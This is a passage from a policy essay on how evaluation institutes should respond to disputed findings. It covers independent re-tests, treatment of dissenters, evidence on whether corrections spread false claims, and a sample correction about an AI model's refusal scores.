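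The institute should choose an independent laboratory to repeat the test, from a country with no obvious stake in the result, and announce the laboratory's name, its method and the date it will report. The laboratory should publish its work under its own name. The complaining government or company can object to a proposed laboratory for a good reason, but if it rejects three, the review board should choose. Before the re-test starts, the institute should say what score would make it withdraw the finding.

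**Institutes should not attack the dissenter.** Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, dismissed an Indian government paper that played down the melting of Himalayan glaciers as "voodoo science". About two months later, the IPCC had to admit that its date for the glaciers' disappearance was wrong. The paper had weaknesses too, but people remembered the insult. A dissenter may also be the best person to correct those who exaggerate her views. Henderson acknowledged within the OPCW that he might be wrong, which most of his supporters did not do. An institute could ask a dissenter to approve a short joint statement of what she does and does not claim.

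### Does replying spread the claim?

Press officers often prefer to ignore a false claim because a reply may spread it to people who haven't heard it. Üzümcü's policy of not arguing with governments in public followed similar reasoning, and it also kept his staff out of long political disputes.

The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and two colleagues tested the first worry in 2020, in three experiments with 1,718 people. They corrected false claims that were new to the participants, then measured the participants' beliefs a week later. Overall, people who had read a correction were no more likely to hold the false belief than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. This suggests that a clear correction does little harm to those who read it. But the experiments did not measure whether an official reply leads more newspapers to cover a story, which it probably does.

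The institute should prepare a reply to every serious claim but not publish every reply immediately. It can hold a reply if the claim has reached only a few small accounts. It should publish as soon as a government, a large news organisation or a company's sales team repeats the claim, or if people might act on it in dangerous ways. If the claim is true, the institute should answer immediately, even if few people have noticed it.

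The reply should begin with the correct result, so that someone who reads only the first sentence learns something true. In the scenario with the cropped score sheet, the institute could write:

> Model M refused 94 of 100 dangerous requests. An image now circulating shows 97 failures out of 100. Those results are from a test copy with its safeguards removed, which we use to check our scoring. The full score sheet is on our website, without the dangerous requests. Japan's AI Safety Institute will repeat the test and publish its results by 12 March.
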